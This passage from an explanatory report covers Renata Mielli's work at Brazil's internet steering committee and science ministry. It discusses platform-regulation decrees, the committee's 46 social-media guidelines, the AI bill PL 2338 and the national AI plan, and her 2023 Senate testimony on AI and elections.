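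The committee was also trying to influence the Supreme Court, which was reviewing article 19 of the Marco Civil, the rule on when platforms are liable for what users post. It filed a classification of online services, and its representatives gave Justice Edson Fachin a copy. Mielli saw the document as a reason to ask other justices for meetings.

In May 2026 the government issued two decrees that put much of the court's ruling into administrative rules. The law firm BMA describes the result as a move from a mostly reactive system of liability towards one based on duties. Three years after the argument over who should supervise platforms under PL 2630, the decrees gave the power to regulate and supervise the new system to the data protection agency, ANPD, rather than to CGI.br or Anatel. They came into force on 20 July. CGI.br's response, *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos. 12.975/2026 e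 12.976/2026* (2026), refers to both the committee's principles and its classification of services.

### What the 46 guidelines ask for

On 17 September 2026 the committee published 46 guidelines for regulating social media, as reported in Brasil de Fato's *Comitê Gestor da Internet publica diretriz para regular redes sociais* (2026). They have no force of law. Band's *Comitê Gestor da Internet propõe diretrizes para regular redes sociais* lists six themes: sovereignty and jurisdiction; transparency; economics and competition; human rights; prevention and responsibility; and governance, including "asymmetric" regulation, under which larger and more important platforms would have heavier duties.

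According to Borges (2026), in *Guia para regulação das redes sociais*, a foreign platform serving Brazilians would need an office or legal representative in the country. Whether it counts as serving them would depend on its number of users, its business relations and its content in Portuguese. Brazilian authorities should be able to get Brazilians' data stored abroad through a court or administrative order. The administrative route is likely to be more controversial, since it could let an agency obtain data without going to a judge.

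Platforms would have to publish their internal rules and the number of moderation decisions they make in Brazil. They would also report what share of those decisions was automated, how many began with a complaint, and how well their moderation teams know Portuguese. Accredited research institutions would get detailed data for free. There would be public libraries of advertisements and labels for AI-generated content, and the person who made the content could challenge a decision. Platforms would also have to explain how their algorithms decide the visibility of public-interest journalism, a concern from Mielli's years in the media movement.

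The largest platforms could not favour their own products over rivals'. Competition authorities could order them to share data and, in serious and repeated cases, separate parts of their business or break up the group.

To protect elections, the guidelines would stop platforms from recommending anti-democratic content, making money from it or accepting payment to promote it. This would limit a post's spread without necessarily removing it. The effect would still depend largely on who decides what is anti-democratic, and a broad definition could cover ordinary attacks on the government or the courts. Senado Notícias' *Regulação das redes sociais divide especialistas em audiência no Senado* (2026) reports that at a hearing of Congress's communication council three days before the launch, some speakers wanted more transparency and action against hate speech and disinformation, while others warned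 of excessive restrictions.

Borges interviewed two lawyers, Jayme Pinheiro Neto and Débora Romanov, who thought public bodies could use the guidelines as a reference immediately but that general new obligations needed a law. Romes de Araújo, a software engineering professor, expected companies to resist because the recommendation systems that regulators want to audit also keep users on the screen and bring in advertising revenue. He added that the state lacks the companies' technical capacity, which would make even a good law hard to enforce.

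### The call for a general law

After the October 2026 elections, the committee called for "general and robust" regulation of social media. It also wanted an investigation into whether platforms had treated candidates unequally during the campaign, and scrutiny of mass messaging and of paid promotion of anti-democratic content. Members had discussed the recommendations in November, and Jeronymo reported them on 4 December with Mielli's comments.

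Mielli argued that Brazil has no comprehensive law on what platforms must do, so the Supreme Court and the Superior Electoral Court have been filling the gap. She said that enforcing the existing rules is much harder without a regulator to follow up. PL 2630 had come closest to a comprehensive law but "did not prosper". She wanted Congress to debate a new one with broad participation from society and every sector, and cautioned that people's relationship with platforms would also have to change, which takes time.

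ANPD had been supervising the new liability rules since July, so her complaint about the missing regulator seems to have meant one with a mandate from Congress covering platforms in general. A decree can fill in the details of the Marco Civil, but it is a doubtful basis for new duties such as free data access for researchers. The specialists Maranhão and Cintra de Melo (2026) shared her view of the courts, arguing in *Qual regulação para as redes digitais?* that the two courts' decisions treat a symptom and that Brazil still needs a law requiring platforms to be transparent.

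### Work abroad

Mielli has worked abroad for the committee since at least ICANN 78, the October 2023 meeting in Hamburg of the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide. In November 2025 she reported that the government had accepted the request for committee members to join its delegation to the United Nations' review of the World Summit on the Information Society. Nivaldo Cleto, Evangelista and Rodolfo Avelino were to go. According to CGI.br, some members had questions about the procedure, so Mielli presented the records and stressed that the delegation was the Brazilian government's, not the committee's.

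She also told members that the latest draft of the review's text had changed its reference to the NETmundial guidelines. CGI.br had hosted the São Paulo meeting that produced these guidelines on multistakeholder governance in April 2024, so it had an interest in keeping them in a UN document. Other members also represent the committee abroad. Marcelo Fornazin, from the scientific community, presented the ten principles in Córdoba, Argentina, in November 2025, according to Oms.

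### Her position in December 2026

Mielli was still coordinator on 4 December 2026, and no successor had been announced since the general election. The next presidential term begins on 5 January 2027. The ministers who take office then can keep her or replace her by issuing a short order like the one that appointed her.

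## What does she do at the science ministry, and what has she said about AI?

Mielli's other government post, special adviser to the science minister, is much less publicly documented than her committee seat. A 2025 NIC.br profile gives her that title, as does MLex's *Brazil needs its own solutions to shield teens online, official says*, which reports her views. Neither gives a start date or lists her duties, and it is unclear whether she still held the post in late 2026.

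On CGI.br, Mielli has to broker agreement among the sectors. As an adviser, she works for one minister and can argue openly for a government policy, but the minister decides. Her statements as adviser therefore do not commit the committee, and its notes do not show what she personally thinks.

### The Brazilian AI plan

The ministry's biggest AI project is the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), with about 23 billion reais of planned investment between 2024 and 2028. According to MCTI's *Ata da Reunião Ordinária do Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2024), the minister, Luciana Santos, presented the latest draft to the national science council on 23 July 2024. The full council met to consider the proposal six days later. The July draft contained 62 actions along five lines:

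| Line | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and development | 15 | A supercomputer for Brazilian research |
| Dissemination and training | 14 | AI training at all levels of education |
| Public services | 14 | Government data in a "sovereign cloud" |
| Business innovation | 12 | High-capacity green data centres |
| Regulation and governance | 7 | A method for assessing risk |

The ministry later renamed the last line "support for" regulation and governance, which was more accurate, since Congress was already writing the law.

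The ministry drafted the plan through workshops and one-to-one meetings with other bodies. It called this process highly participatory in *PD&I no contexto do PBIA e Ações em curso para fortalecer IA* (2024), a set of MCTI slides for an industry audience. Council members mostly praised the result, though several wanted changes. Emmanuel Tourinho, representing the heads of federal universities, warned that the workers who make AI possible have increasingly precarious jobs, and he wanted the plan to cover them. Jailson Bittencourt de Andrade, from the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, thought the country needed a network of advanced computing as well as central supercomputers. The planning ministry asked for realistic actions and budget details. The request was reasonable because MCTI's *Plano Brasileiro de IA* describes its 2.9 billion reais from the annual federal budget as a projection that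 each year's budget must confirm.

Mielli's role in the plan is undocumented. She is not on the attendance list for the July meeting, where Santos presented the plan and Henrique Miguel, the ministry's secretary for digital transformation, also spoke. When senators wanted information about the plan in 2024, they called the minister, according to Senado Federal. Hugo Valadares, a director at the ministry, presented the plan to the Chamber of Deputies in August 2025.

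Valadares's MCTI slides, *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*, describe a working group of 15 ministries, agencies and public funding bodies that monitors the plan and reports on it every year. The science ministry coordinates the group, and CGI.br is not a member. These documents do not credit Mielli with drafting, defending or monitoring the plan, though she may well have discussed it with the minister in private.

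### PL 2338

While the ministry planned investment, Congress worked on PL 2338, the 2023 bill to regulate AI. The bill bans uses with "excessive" risk, such as systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, and puts heavier duties on high-risk systems. Most other systems have only a few basic obligations, although generative and general-purpose AI has extra ones. Risk depends more on the use than on the technology. Facial recognition, for example, can be low-risk when it unlocks a phone and high-risk when it is used to monitor crowds (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, and a special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, delayed the vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta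 adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

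### Her speech to the Senate

Mielli made her fullest statement on AI on 31 October 2023, before the Senate vote, when she spoke by video to the Senate's temporary committee on AI as coordinator of CGI.br. The subject was AI in elections, the spread of information, and the risks to journalism and democracy, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

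She described AI as automated systems that perform specific tasks by finding statistical patterns in large amounts of data. She said weather patterns can help a country prepare for disasters and save crops, but patterns in people's behaviour are more dangerous because campaigns can use them to influence votes. Her example was Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target voters with political messages based on their psychological profiles. She considered it an early form of what newer systems could do more precisely.

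She also objected to words such as "intelligence", "learning" and "decisions". She thought they make people see AI as clever and neutral, and so question its answers less. That is plausible, but she gave no evidence. Her own description also had a weakness, because ChatGPT, which she had used to prepare for the hearing, could already do a wide range of tasks.

Her main concern was trust, because users cannot tell which data or steps led to an answer, and a system can send millions of people different messages about the same subject. A campaign could tell each voter what they want to hear. Mielli accepted that it is partly good for people to find candidates they agree with, but argued that a strong democracy also depends on their encountering opinions that challenge their own. This is close to the argument about the public sphere in her academic work.

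Two of her supporting points were weaker. She suggested that ChatGPT would probably answer two people differently because it had a profile of each, but in 2023 the more likely reason was that the system's word selection was partly random. She also told senators that when she entered the hearing's title into ChatGPT, it listed polarisation through personalised messages among its ideas. This is weak evidence, especially since she had just said these tools have no commitment to the truth.

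She thought a label reading "made by AI" was not enough, and proposed also telling people what the content is for, who produced it and who is distributing it. The added information would help, since a harmless campaign poster and a fabricated confession could both carry the simpler label. It would work best for official advertising, which has a known sponsor, and less well for an anonymous video in a private messaging group, because someone who sets out to deceive voters is unlikely to declare that purpose.

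### The case for waiting

Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, made the strongest objection at the hearing. She supported regulating AI and thought PL 2338 was the best bill in Congress, but not ready to become law. It was only six months old and did not yet deal with generative AI, whereas Europe had started its process in 2018 and Brazil had debated the Marco Civil for five years. Kaufman feared that a very complex law would favour large companies, which can always find ways to comply, and that a very general one would protect nobody. She wanted the agencies that already regulate each sector to take the lead, and proposed a council of regulators and university researchers to work out the rules.

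Mielli took no position on the bill in her speech, so Kaufman was not answering her directly. But Kaufman also asked how anyone could supervise a technology that reveals little or nothing about how it works. The same problem applies to Mielli's labels, because someone would have to check them.

Tainá Aguiar Junquilho, a law professor and member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, disagreed with the case for delay. She argued that, with municipal elections due in 2024, the state could not just wait to see what happened. She thought a law without a central supervisory body would fail, and cited CGI.br as an example of how such a body could include different sectors.

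The bill has since moved towards both of them. It now covers generative AI, and it makes ANPD the coordinator of a system in which sector regulators keep authority over their own areas. Kaufman's point about haste is less persuasive now that the bill has been in Congress for more than three years, but her question about enforcement still needs an answer.

Mielli has continued to push for regulation. At the January 2025 hearing on Meta's new moderation rules, she said she was worried that Congress had abandoned the debate on regulating social networks, according to Congresso em Foco.

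### What CGI.br wants from the bill

The committee made AI one of its priorities for 2024–2027. In July 2024 its members saw a presentation on the bill's aims and disputed points (CGI.br's *PL 2338/2023 sobre o desenvolvimento, implementação e uso de Sistemas de Inteligência* (2024)). On 14 November 2025 the committee publicly supported regulation and treated the bill as a starting point (CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial* (2025)). It asked for lighter duties for small companies and research institutions and for attention to the environmental risks of data centres, and it rejected the idea that AI is neutral. Mielli had told the Senate much the same, but so had other speakers, so the wording was not necessarily hers.

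CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre o atual debate em torno da regulação da Inteligência* (January 2026) stresses the urgency of regulation. The committee also asked the Chamber to leave enough time between publishing the new text and voting on it for each sector to study the changes.

A longer technical note from early 2026 goes through the bill's articles. Article 12 lets companies assess the risk of their AI systems before release but doesn't require it. CGI.br wants to make the assessment mandatory, because a company that has not done one cannot know which rules apply to it. Small firms could do a simpler version. The committee would also delete article 77, which leaves AI systems that affect free expression, including automated content moderation, to a separate law.

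The note uses Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, to show why the ban's wording matters. The bill bans systems built "with the purpose" of causing certain harms. Grok was accused of producing sexual images of women and children on a large scale, but its makers presented it as a general assistant, so the ban might not apply. The committee proposes letting regulators ban a system if an official investigation proves that its developer repeatedly failed to prevent such uses. It also proposes banning AI systems for making sexual images of anyone without their consent, because the bill protects only children and adolescents, while women make up more than 90% of the targets of sexual deepfakes.

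The committee wants stricter limits on live facial recognition in public places than the Senate does. The bill bans it but allows exceptions, for example to find missing people or catch someone committing a serious crime. CGI.br replies that a camera can find one person only by scanning everyone who passes, so the exceptions would require constant surveillance. It cites Buenos Aires, where a system for finding about 40,000 fugitives was used to obtain personal information on some 10 million people. In Brazil, 495 active facial recognition projects could be watching 87 million people. The committee proposes a much stricter process for exceptions rather than a complete ban. Its draft removes all the exceptions in the bill but lets regulators create new ones under a specific law, after public consultation and with judicial control.

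At the 2023 hearing, Marcelo Rech, president of the national newspaper association, claimed that about a third of the material behind models such as ChatGPT came from professional journalism, without permission or payment. He also said that developers do not disclose their sources, so his figure can only be an estimate. Mielli did not discuss copyright or AI's effects on jobs in her speech. The committee later insisted that an AI law should at least set out basic copyright rights and duties, even if more detailed rules follow.

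### Digital sovereignty

In its November 2025 note, the committee called the right to regulate a central part of national sovereignty. But its members had not agreed on what digital sovereignty means. In February 2026 they set up an advisory chamber on emerging technologies, sovereignty and innovation, with 16 outside members, four each from government, business, science and civil society. Its coordinator, Rodolfo Avelino, said in Insper's *Câmara temática do CGI.br amplia debate sobre soberania digital* (2026) that each sector saw the subject differently: government members might think of the state's legal relations with technology suppliers, academics of the ability to master key technologies, and companies of competitiveness. The chamber planned a workshop in September and a technical publication by the end of the year.

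The science ministry's own paper on the subject, *Soberania Digital no Brasil* (Belli, May 2026), defines digital sovereignty as the ability to understand, develop and effectively regulate digital technology, and stresses that this does not mean isolation. Brazil has large reserves of critical minerals and mostly renewable energy, but depends on foreign chips and cloud services. One of the paper's remedies is to use government purchasing to support Brazilian technology.

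The paper credits Luca Belli, of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, as its author, along with technical teams from the ministry and a research centre, CGEE. It does not credit Mielli. According to the credits, the opinions are Belli's alone, so it would be a mistake to treat the paper as Mielli's view or the ministry's official one.

### Protecting children online

Mielli's comments on child protection show her work as an adviser more clearly. According to MLex, she said that technology to protect children and adolescents online in Brazil must initially come from the government. The committee's advice on the ECA Digital instead addressed how much the law should demand of each company.

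TeleSíntese's *CGI.br propõe gradação regulatória para aplicação do ECA Digital* (2026) reported the committee's answer on 6 July. The committee said duties should depend on a service's function, its size, the risk it creates, what is technically possible and how much it influences the spread of other people's content. It did not want ANPD to treat an operating system, which lets someone control a machine, like a social platform, which may recommend posts and spread them to a large audience.

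Mielli's view and the committee's advice are compatible. For example, a public age-check tool could spare small developers the cost of building their own, while large platforms kept heavier duties. But a government tool could also record which services people use, so it would have to be designed to prevent that. Private tools would pose a similar privacy problem, since companies could collect the same information.
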